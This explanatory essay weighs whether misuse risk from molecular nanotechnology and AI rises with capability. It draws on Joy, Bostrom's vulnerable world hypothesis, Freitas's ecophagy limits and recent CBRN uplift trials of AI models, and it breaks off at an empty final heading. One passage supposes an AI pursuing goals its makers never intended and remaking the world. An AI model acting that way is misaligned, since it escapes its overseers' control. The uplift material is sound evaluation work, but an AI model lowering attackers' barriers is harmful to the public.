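# Does the risk from widely available nanotechnology and AI grow with human capability, and could one misuser cause a catastrophe?

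## The claim and the terms it uses

Technology increases what one person can do, including the harm they can cause. If that continues for long enough, and if the means are easy to obtain, a person or small group might one day be able to cause a global catastrophe. The technologies most often mentioned as possible means are artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology, and an advanced form of nanotechnology that nobody has yet built. This danger may grow with human capability, whereas many others shrink as societies become richer and more skilled. Vaccines and sanitation have made epidemics less deadly, good transport and food reserves have made famines rarer, and an earthquake usually kills fewer people in a rich country than in a poor one.

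The argument has five premises, and a reader can test each of them separately:

1. The harm that one person can do increases as technology advances.
2. Access to the means spreads, from a few governments and laboratories to a large part of the public.
3. Among the many people with access, a few would use it to cause mass harm.
4. One success is enough for a catastrophe.
5. Defence does not close the gap.

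At least one of these premises fails for every familiar technology. Hundreds of millions of people can get a car, and a few have deliberately driven one into a crowd, but no driver can kill a nation's population. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but only nine states have any. The worry is about a technology for which all five premises hold.

The claim contains two conclusions that need different support. To show that one misuser could cause a catastrophe, it is enough that the premises are all true at the same time at some level of technology, even if only for a few years. Showing that the risk grows with human capability is harder, because destructive power and access must keep increasing and defence must keep falling short.

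### From runaway machines to dangerous people

The engineer Eric Drexler gave an early warning in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation* about machines that copy themselves and run out of control, a scenario that people came to call "grey goo". Drexler's subject was molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology that would build products by placing molecules with precise mechanical control. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports a conversation in which Drexler pictures the mature technology as a programmable "nanofactory", desktop-sized or larger, that would run on common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

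Grey goo is mainly a fear of accidents, and Drexler later considerably weakened the case for it. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he published a paper that year arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. If so, nobody has to build a dangerous replicator to make a useful factory. But this would not stop someone from building one deliberately or using the factory to make weapons.

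Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, put such people at the centre of *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*. He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with what genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might bring in the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, raw materials that were effectively unavailable and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large plants, so that knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication would multiply the effect, because one engineered organism or self-copying machine can become many, while a bomb goes off only once.

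A passing remark by Joy illustrates the logic. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people over seventeen years. He reminded Joy of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, maddened by the murder of his family, releases a plague in revenge. Joy commented that the world was lucky Kaczynski had chosen mathematics rather than molecular biology. Kaczynski had both the will to kill and the persistence, and on this reading the limits of his weapon kept the death toll at three.

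Joy also saw how access might spread even when a technology is very hard to develop at first. The United States unilaterally gave up developing biological weapons, and Joy traces the decision to a realisation that they would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy. This is plausible for knowledge. It is less obviously true of equipment and practical skill, which instructions do not supply, so the claim that "knowledge alone" would be enough is the easiest part of Joy's case to doubt.

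In an early reply, Brown and Duguid doubted this whole way of forecasting. They recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear generator in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. The comparison is a fair warning against Joy's confidence in 2000 that the world was on the brink of such power. It is a weaker objection to the claim that somebody would use such power if it became cheap and common. Home reactors never arrived, so the 1950s can't show what people would have done with them.

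The best-known short version of the argument is the half-joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher on the risks of AI, proposed in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Under this law, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. (The original Moore's law describes the steady exponential improvement of computer chips.) There is no data behind it, and IQ is a poor measure of what stops would-be attackers, who may be clever enough but lack money, materials or laboratory experience. Taken literally, though, it shows how a slow fall in difficulty can produce a fast rise in the number of people capable of destroying the world. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If destroying the world takes an IQ of 145 today, about one person in 740 qualifies, or 11 million people in a population of eight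 billion. After 22.5 years the threshold is 130, which 180 million people reach. After 45 years it is 115, which 1.3 billion people reach, more than a hundred times as many as today.

### The urn and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most careful version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits this more to luck than to care, and notes that people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

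Bostrom rewrites the history of nuclear physics to show what a black ball might be like. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

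Szilard could not then have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without explaining his reasons, which would have spread the secret. Even if the American president backed him and nuclear physics were banned, dismissed students and professors would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. Governments could then try to remove the ingredients, but glass and metal are everywhere. Even in his optimistic scenario, Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people acting out of curiosity would destroy many cities, and that states would respond with informants, raids on private homes and summary executions. In his pessimistic scenario, order collapses and the fighting stops only when nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

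People could not make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen because the special material is hard to produce. This was lucky, since nobody in 1930 could have counted on that fact about physics. The energy itself is inexpensive. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 if bought as electricity at about five cents per kilowatt-hour, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars.

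Bostrom moves from the thought experiment to a general claim, the vulnerable world hypothesis. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has gone far enough in leaving the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is a world order with three features, all of which the present one has. First, preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, global governance is limited. States have no dependable mechanism for solving coordination problems between them, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives are diverse. Many people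 and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would bring down civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

The hypothesis differs from the claim that risk rises with capability. It could be true even if the danger never climbed steadily, because a world could be quite safe for two centuries and then draw one black ball. It could also be true without any misuser. Bostrom counts a world as vulnerable if it has a technology that rewards whichever state strikes first, or a much worse version of global warming.

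Bostrom considers it "an open question" whether the world is vulnerable, but says the evidence does not justify any confidence that the hypothesis is false. Even if it is true, civilisation would not necessarily be doomed, because stronger policing or governance might avert the danger, though these measures would have drawbacks.

The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with policing and governance as they are. One argument for it is that if such ruin were easy to cause, it would have happened by chance long ago and nobody would be here now. Nielsen replies that there are so many ways to arrange matter that billions of years of accidents have sampled only a tiny fraction of them, whereas a person who understands the science can search where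 the danger lies.

He illustrates this with an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there, and the idea would seem absurd until somebody learned enough chemistry to start a fire that burned across the planet. The example shows why a long safe history is weak evidence about dangers that only deliberate research could find, though it does not make a black ball on Earth likely.

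The urn metaphor misleads in one respect, because a ball's colour is fixed while the danger of a technology depends on the world around it. Nielsen gives the example of disease, where the harm a microbe can do depends on the immunity people already have. Bostrom allows for this by describing vulnerabilities that open and close. In his "easy nukes" story, the danger begins with the discovery and would end if protection against the explosions became affordable. The order in which inventions arrive can therefore matter as much as which ones arrive.

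### Catastrophe, hazard rate and the offence-defence balance

Bostrom's definition of civilisational devastation is a useful threshold for "catastrophe". It covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic measures such as intense surveillance, and people who detest surveillance might accept it to prevent something much less bad than extinction. An attack that killed ten million people would be far worse than any act of terrorism in history, but its death toll would still be less than one hundredth of the 1.2 billion. Evidence that a technology could help someone kill thousands is therefore not yet evidence that it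 could help someone devastate civilisation.

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet. A danger grows with capability if its hazard rate rises as capability does. If the rate stays at *h*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A rate of 0.1 per cent a year gives about 10 per cent over a century, and a rate of 1 per cent gives 63 per cent. If the rate changes over time, the cumulative risk, *H*, is the sum of the rate over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Catastrophe eventually becomes practically certain if *H* grows without limit, but if *H* levels off, there is a lasting chance that it never happens.

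Twenty-six years have passed since Joy's essay without a catastrophe of this kind, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. By the same arithmetic, the chance of 26 years without a catastrophe is 77 per cent at a constant hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, and about 50 per cent at 2.6 per cent a year. The record is stronger evidence against rates of 10 per cent or more, at which the chance is about 6 per cent or lower. It does not establish what the rate will be once the technology has changed.

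The offence-defence balance compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent or withstand the attack. Yudkowsky thinks it has favoured the attacker for most of history: guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion, so nuclear states rely on fear of retaliation. Such deterrence works on governments with territory to lose, but it works much less well on a person who does not expect to survive or whom nobody can identify.

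### What counts as misuse

A misuser is a person or small group whose use of a technology causes mass harm, either deliberately or through reckless misjudgement. Deliberate mass killers are rare. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, says that few people would prefer to destroy the world, since even villains need a world in which to enjoy their profits. He expects that most people who did destroy it would be surprised to have done so. The definition includes recklessness because someone who releases a dangerous thing to make a point or extort money, and misjudges how far it will spread, can do as much damage as someone who wanted that result.

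An accident is different, because the people responsible neither seek the harm nor knowingly risk it. Bostrom's example is the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons, but the yield was fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. If a similar mistake had hidden a danger to the whole planet, it could have caused a global catastrophe without anyone's malice. Writers on nanotechnology have long made this distinction too, and the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* treats accidents and abuse as separate problems. Better calculation and more cautious testing help prevent mistakes but do little to stop someone who intends harm.

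AI also poses a hazard separate from misuse, that a system might pursue aims its makers never intended. Yudkowsky's chapter is mostly about this hazard, although his law of mad science concerns people. In the extreme case he considers, a machine far more intelligent than its makers acquires molecular manufacturing and rearranges the world to suit its own goals, without any human wishing it. A person misuses AI by directing a system towards mass harm, or by getting from it the help needed to carry out an attack.

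Wars between states also fall outside the definition. Bostrom observes that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, a handful of nuclear powers would be little cause for alarm. The danger of a first strike comes from an incentive that would lead ordinary leaders to launch one. Misuse is dangerous even without such an incentive, because if eight billion people had the means, one in a million would be eight thousand people.

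## What advanced nanotechnology would put in one person's hands

Most products now sold as nanotechnology do not matter for this argument. They include computer chips with features a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide and sunscreens with tiny particles that block ultraviolet light. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, in their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), explain why such products bring no new kind of danger. Large machines make small, simple things, which people must then build into finished products by ordinary means, so ordinary industry limits the harm they can do. Some of the particles may be toxic, and Phoenix and Treder want them tested like any other industrial material.

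Molecular manufacturing, which does not yet exist, would use tiny machines to build large things, including more machines. Phoenix and Treder identify it as the one branch of nanotechnology that might cause a global catastrophe.

### A factory that can copy itself

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift and react when they collide in the right way. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which small mechanical devices hold reactive molecules and press them together at a chosen spot, so that a bond forms where the design calls for one. In a factory based on this process, conveyors would carry the resulting parts to larger devices, which would join them into bigger parts, until they formed an object a person could hold. A computer would direct every step, and the same factory could make many different products, including the parts for another factory.

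Copying matters because atoms are so small. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ of them. In the exchange of letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler expected each device to perform around a million operations a second. Even if every operation placed an atom, a factory would need almost five million billion devices to produce a kilogram in three hours. Nobody could build that many one at a time, but a single device and its copies could reach that number in about 52 doublings.

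Such a factory's products would be cheap. Phoenix and Treder cite a preliminary estimate that making each kilogram would take 200 kilowatt-hours of energy, which would cost $10 at five cents per kilowatt-hour. They expect the raw material to add a few dollars. Labour and equipment would add very little, so intricate machinery might cost about as much per kilogram as anything else the factory made.

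It would also be easy to hide, because inspectors would have no uranium or enrichment plant to find. Phoenix and Treder suppose that someone could smuggle a "starter" factory more easily than a stick of gum and then use it to build larger ones.

The most important effect for misuse may be that people would need less skill. Instructions alone supply neither equipment nor practice, which was the weak point in Joy's case, but a nanofactory would supply the equipment and do the work. Phoenix and Treder expect an unrestricted nanofactory to build any device in its repertoire without any skill from the user, although using the device might still take some.

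Someone would first have to design the weapon. Phoenix and Treder note that pasting a motor into a computer drawing is much easier than controlling that motor in a real robot, and they expect software to take most of the effort in developing any weapon that responds to its surroundings. AI that writes software would make this work easier. The difficulty protects the world only until one capable designer finishes and the file gets out, after which anyone with a factory and a copy of the file can make the weapon.

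Growth would also have physical limits. In GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix points out that a factory able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month. Thirty doublings do give 1.07 billion. But if each factory weighed a kilogram, building them all would take about 200 terawatt-hours at the estimate above, roughly the electricity South Africa uses in a year. Nobody could draw that from the grid unnoticed. Factories might build their own solar collectors, as Phoenix and Treder suggest, but enough collectors to replace a national grid would also be hard to hide. A secret workshop could therefore grow a great deal, but it could not keep doubling daily for a whole month.

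### Bostrom's period of vulnerability

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) considers how a single person could misuse advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom expects the mature technology to include self-copying robots the size of bacteria that can feed on organic matter. A malicious person who released such robots might cause the extinction of intelligent life on Earth. He judges these robots considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against them. If he is right, the robots will probably exist before the defence does, and in the meantime the only protection is to keep the technology out of the wrong hands. He argues that this would be hard because there would be no rare materials or large plants to watch for.

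Bostrom listed the misuse of nanotechnology first among the sudden ways intelligent life might end, ahead of nuclear war. He ordered the list roughly by probability, but offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim.

The defence he had in mind was the "active shield", Drexler's idea of a worldwide system of machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system destroys germs. Defence looks like the harder task because an attacker needs only one design that works, and chooses where and when to release it. The shield must already be in place everywhere, recognise devices nobody has seen before and leave living things alone. In his *Wired* essay, Joy argued that a shield would itself be extremely dangerous, since it might attack the biosphere as an autoimmune disease attacks the body.

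The nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle were more hopeful. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), they thought that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. They also opposed giving up the research, because they thought a ban would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups that might otherwise build defences.

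The remaining option is to control access. The Foresight Institute accepts that if anyone were free to build anything, someone would eventually build a dangerous replicator and release it, "if only out of sheer spite". One remedy it describes is to sell the public only factories that make approved products and can't copy themselves. Researchers would test everything else in sealed, microscopic laboratories that let out only information. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) likewise favours a self-contained, centrally controlled factory that many people could use.

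Sealed laboratories would prevent escapes but do less to prevent misuse. A misuser with an unrestricted factory would still need a design, and a design file taken out of the laboratory would be as useful to that person as a finished machine. Restricting factories has a similar weakness, because one unrestricted factory could make more of them. These controls would have to work almost without exception for as long as the period of vulnerability lasted.

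The Foresight Institute expects some warning because, it argues, causes attract protesters before stone-throwers and lead to letter bombs before car bombs. This is a reasonable account of political violence, but it is less reassuring about a weapon that copies itself, because even an early, clumsy attempt might be a disaster.

### Runaway replicators reconsidered

Bostrom compared attack and defence by judgement, without calculation. Freitas (2000) had already tried to quantify the attack in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment, and Freitas asked how fast self-copying machines could turn the living world into copies of themselves.

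Freitas found that heat is one of the main limits. He estimates that breaking up living matter and rebuilding it as machinery would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram for foreseeable designs, and this energy ends up as heat. A process slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, would need around 20 months to finish. A faster process would release more heat each second and warm the planet more, so the authorities would notice it sooner. Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough to leave time to deploy defences.

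This rules out the popular image of a world that dissolves within hours, before anyone can react, at least for the machines Freitas considered foreseeable, but it is less reassuring about misuse. The result depends on the assumed energy cost. Freitas knew of no design that could work with far less waste heat, but he did not show that one was impossible. His 20 months are also the time needed to consume the whole biosphere, and the death toll could reach Bostrom's later threshold for civilisational devastation long before then. Noticing an outbreak also helps only if somebody has already built the means to stop it.

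Phoenix and Treder use a point from Freitas to argue that stopping an outbreak of replicators may be easier than it sounds. Suppose that *N* replicators multiply at a rate *r*, and that a fixed number *C* of cleaning robots destroys them. If a robot spends most of its time searching, it finds replicators in proportion to how common they are, and so destroys *kN* of them per unit of time, where *k* measures how well it searches. The number of replicators then changes at the rate (*r* − *kC*)*N*. They die out whenever *C* is greater than *r*/*k*, however many there were at the start, so the cleaning robots do not need to multiply as fast as the replicators. The formula holds only while searching takes most of the robots' time, and the *C* needed for a whole planet might be enormous. Phoenix and Treder themselves think that cleaning up an outbreak would probably be impossible with present technology,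 and difficult or perhaps impossible even with molecular manufacturing.

The bigger change was in why anyone would build a replicator. When Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation*, he imagined manufacturing by swarms of small self-copying assemblers, which might escape. By 2004, in the paper that brought the "grey goo" retraction, he and Phoenix had described a factory instead. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) compares this factory to a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer. The factory can make another factory, but only from materials and designs that somebody feeds it, and none of its parts could survive outdoors.

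A replicator that lives in the wild would also have to move about, find raw materials, turn them into usable chemicals and power, and carry the complete instructions for its own construction, all in a very small body. The Foresight Institute compares this with designing a car that forages for its fuel in a forest. Such a car would be harder to design, cost more and break down more often than one that runs on petrol, so no manufacturer would build one, and no ordinary car would turn into one by accident.

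Drexler later called grey goo an "obsolete distraction", arguing that nobody had an incentive to do such difficult engineering. But he was considering people who want useful products or effective weapons. Phoenix and Treder say that irresponsible hobbyists, apocalyptic sects and blackmailers might try anyway. Drexler accepts that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. In the GiveWell conversation, Phoenix thinks someone will probably attempt it eventually, though he expects other dangers to arrive well before an attempt could succeed.

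In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) give little weight to the scenario in which someone uses a replicator to destroy all life. They argue that few people want to do this, and that those few are unlikely to have the extensive technical capacity it requires. This argument is persuasive for the technology's first years, when building a replicator would take a large team of specialists, but it becomes weaker if later tools do the specialists' work.

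Bostrom's argument still stands, because it requires a device that one person could obtain and that the world could not yet stop, and that device does not have to be a replicator.

### Weapons in quantity

Phoenix and Treder think that more ordinary weapons are the greater danger. Molecular manufacturing would make almost every kind of weapon lighter and stronger, and would let its owner produce new designs within hours and in very large numbers. They know of no detailed study of such weapons, but suggest as a lower limit that one briefcase full could plausibly kill a large percentage of the people in an unprotected stadium.

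An attack that killed everyone in a stadium would kill perhaps 50,000 people. Civilisational devastation means at least 1.2 billion deaths, so it would take 24,000 such attacks. A bomb-maker today could never assemble that many weapons alone, but a workshop that doubled its output every day would pass that number in fifteen days, so the supply of hardware might no longer limit an attacker. The attacker would still have to deliver the weapons across the world without being caught and overcome any defences that other people had built with the same factories. Premise 4, that one success is enough, therefore looks much weaker for these weapons than for a self-copying one, because a misuser would have to succeed thousands of times or find a weapon far worse than the lower limit.

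Phoenix and Treder draw the stronger conclusion that, without some protective force, a large number of actors, including individuals, could become able "to destroy all unprotected humans", and that the chance of at least one powerful actor being insane "is not small". Much of the danger therefore depends on defence, and they leave open whether that will be easy or hard, calling this one of the biggest unanswered questions. By 2014 Phoenix had formed a view, and told GiveWell that using nanofactories for attack would be much easier than defending against them, given the scale, number and variety of the weapons they could make.

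Even so, Phoenix and Treder rank two risks well above all others, including a lone attacker: a global war fought with the new weapons, and domination by a government that controls them. The two are connected, since a state that feared losing an arms race might strike first and then rule the losers. Bostrom also thought an arms race between states would remain a danger even if defences against small groups arrived in time.

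Measures against war may make individual misuse easier. Phoenix described two ways the technology might arrive. A government could develop it in secret, perhaps within ten years of starting, or hobbyists and academics could develop it openly, piece by piece. He reversed his earlier position and came to think the open route safer, because it would be gradual and one country would be less likely to gain a decisive lead. But the open route would also put the tools and know-how into thousands of workshops, which is what premise 2 describes. Someone who fears a single misuser more than a war therefore has a reason to prefer the secret route, and neither Phoenix nor anyone else has measured one risk against the other.

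Umbrello and Baum put misuse into a wider account. They treat the total value of molecular manufacturing as a sum,

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X,

whose terms stand for general wealth, the environment, military affairs, other surveillance, artificial intelligence, space travel and anything overlooked. They give no figures, only the likely direction of each effect and a rough idea of its size. The greatest benefit they expect is environmental, because cheap solar power and machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air might largely solve climate change. Two harms stand out. One is that faster computers might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. The other is violence by rogue actors, a group in which they include terrorists as well as states such as North Korea, since small and cheap arsenals would be within reach of more of them and easier to conceal.

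Within military affairs, they weigh this violence against the possibility that cheap precision weapons might persuade nuclear states to give up their warheads. They tentatively expect the gain to outweigh the violence, partly because few rogue actors want global destruction and partly because better sensors would help catch such actors. They also judge the technology as a whole mildly favourably, but say this judgement could turn negative if rogue violence proved a relatively large risk.

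The scarcity of people who would misuse nanotechnology is weaker support than it seems, because cheap nanofactories would give many more people access. The environmental benefit may also have shrunk since 2018, when Umbrello and Baum wrote that solar power was still too expensive to compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. Solar has since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity without nanofactories.

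### Whether anyone can build it

None of these effects will follow if the central machine is impossible. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), thought it was. In 2001 he raised two objections. To control a reaction, a machine would have to hold many atoms at once, and the "fingers" holding them would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky to release the atoms.

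Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. Its devices would hold whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to one another. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, also do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley took up that comparison and wrote that if the factory worked like an enzyme, it would need water, and chemistry in water can't produce steel, silicon or most other materials of modern industry. If it worked without water, it would depend on a chemistry that had eluded researchers for centuries. Drexler chose the dry version, in which conveyors and positioning devices would do the job that liquid does in a cell. He argued that keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but rarely the one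 you want, and he suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made "a very, very short list".

By the end, Drexler and Smalley disagreed about less than the tone of their letters in Baum suggests. Both accepted that mechanical fingers could not handle single atoms and that biological machines work. They still disagreed about how many reactions a dry machine could carry out reliably. Smalley had no proof that there were too few, and Drexler had calculations but no working device. Even a few reactions might be enough if they included the ones a factory needs to make its own parts.

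Soon afterwards, a committee of the US National Academies' National Research Council examined whether manufacturing at the molecular level was technically feasible. Its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), is a chapter of the Council's review of the federal nanotechnology programme. The committee sided with neither man. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, it described the theoretical studies as "visionary engineering analysis". It found the reliability of such systems very difficult to predict and knew of no experiments that could support a prediction, so it recommended doing some.

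Few people took up the suggestion. Phoenix estimated in 2014 that the world was spending about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing, unless a secret programme existed. In 2008 he and Treder had thought the technology might arrive before 2020 if a programme of $100 million to $1 billion began around 2010. Spread over ten years, even the smaller sum would have been ten times what Phoenix believed was being spent, so the missed date is little evidence about whether the machine is possible. But they also expected general progress to make development fairly easy and cheap "well before 2030", and with about three years left there is little sign of that.

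Laboratories can already do some of what Drexler described. A scanning tunnelling microscope, which scans a surface with a very sharp tip, can move single atoms to chosen places, but it is far too slow for manufacturing. Phoenix describes a future stage in which small machines arrange billions of molecules a second. Even at a billion atoms a second, assembling a gram of carbon would take 1.6 million years.

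Progress has been faster with DNA and proteins. Researchers fold strands of DNA into planned shapes and have made hinges and small moving arms out of them. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and AI programs now design proteins that do not occur in nature, including some working enzymes. Nearly all of this work happens in water and produces soft materials, as Smalley would have expected. The work also resembles the first step of the route Drexler recommended in 2003, which was to build molecular machines in liquid and then use them to control where reactions happen.

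Nobody has yet built a machine that makes all its own parts by placing molecules, with few enough errors that the copies also work. Low-cost production in a hidden workshop by an unskilled user would depend on this hypothetical machine. Until it exists, anyone who wants to do harm with self-copying molecular machines has only the ones that biology provides.

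## How AI changes what one person can do

Germs copy themselves without any nanofactory, and people have grown them in laboratories since the nineteenth century. Yet no individual has used one to kill even a thousandth of Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion people. This is mostly because killing on that scale has required scarce materials, years of study, practical skill, several helpers and a lot of time, and almost nobody who wanted to do it has had them all.

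AI can supply some of these things. How much it adds to one person's power depends on which of them that person lacked.

### The barriers before AI

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only published sources. In under three years they produced a design that specialists considered credible. So for about sixty years, a lack of written knowledge has not been the main barrier for a small, able team. Yet no private group has ever built a nuclear weapon, so another barrier has held.

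Private groups lack the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed for a nuclear bomb. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80 per cent of its money on the two sites that produced these materials, and about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. An AI model that explained bomb design perfectly would help with the cheap part of the job, but producing these materials would still require industrial plants that other governments look for.

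Other kinds of attack have other bottlenecks. Breaking into computers needs no rare material and hardly any manual skill, so nearly all of the work is the kind software can do. Biological attacks fall in between. Their materials are more common than enriched uranium, but the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down.

Someone who needs ten specialists for an attack has to find ten who are willing to commit mass murder, and any of them may back out or talk to the police. If an AI can do the specialists' work, the attacker doesn't have to recruit them.

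How much AI helps an attacker depends on which barriers it lowers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of working out what to do, a 5 per cent chance of managing the laboratory work and a 10 per cent chance of getting the materials. If these chances are independent, the attacker succeeds one time in 2,000. An AI model that raises the first chance to 90 per cent makes success nine times as likely, but the attacker still fails more than 99 per cent of the time. Real barriers aren't independent, since a person who is good at one part is often good at another, but a large gain on one step can still leave the whole plan very likely to fail. The same gain can matter a great deal if many people try.

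AI clearly lowers the barriers to getting written knowledge, planning, doing software work and, in some cases, finding out why an experiment went wrong. It does not provide materials or equipment, and it can coach a person through physical work but not do it for them. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure "uplift", the ability a tool gives someone beyond what they could do with other available means.

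### Tests at a desk

The simplest tests compare a model's answers with those of experts. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested more than thirty leading systems since late 2023. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, people with doctorates scored about 38 per cent on a set of difficult open-ended biology questions. The best models scored up to 60 per cent higher, or roughly 61 per cent. On troubleshooting questions, the experts scored 44 per cent and the best models did almost 90 per cent better in relative terms. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

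Answering questions is easier than completing a whole task. *ABC-Bench* (2026) therefore tests AI agents, models that use software tools and work through many steps by themselves, on tasks that combine biology with programming. Leading models also match or exceed human experts on these tasks. In one demonstration, a model wrote the instructions for a routine procedure and successfully ran it on a laboratory robot. This hints that machines may one day take over some of the manual work, though a misuser would first need access to such a robot.

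None of these scores measures uplift, because a model may score well and still be of little use to a particular person. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who don't.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects trials of AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A 2024 trial found no significant difference between teams playing the attacker with and without AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also found no significant difference in a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. In a later trial, people with AI did better than those without by a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. These results are consistent with better models helping more, but the trials differed in their tasks and scoring, so they are only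 rough evidence of a trend.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a larger effect. Its 57 novice participants worked at computers on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

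The commentary *Novice Uplift?* gives the absolute figures behind the 4.16 multiplier. About 5 per cent of answers were correct without AI and 17 per cent with it, so most were still wrong even with AI. (The multiplier comes from a statistical model, so it is not simply the ratio of the two figures.) Someone who is right 17 per cent of the time won't get far in a long piece of work where each step has to be right, unless they have a way to catch the errors.

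UK AISI ran a similar comparison for written laboratory plans. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for people with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if one person in ten succeeded without AI, about one in three would succeed with it. UK AISI also had some of the models' own plans carried out in a real laboratory, and they worked, which makes this evidence firmer than a score on a written test. However, the participants in the comparison did not have to carry out the plans they wrote.

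### Tests at a laboratory bench

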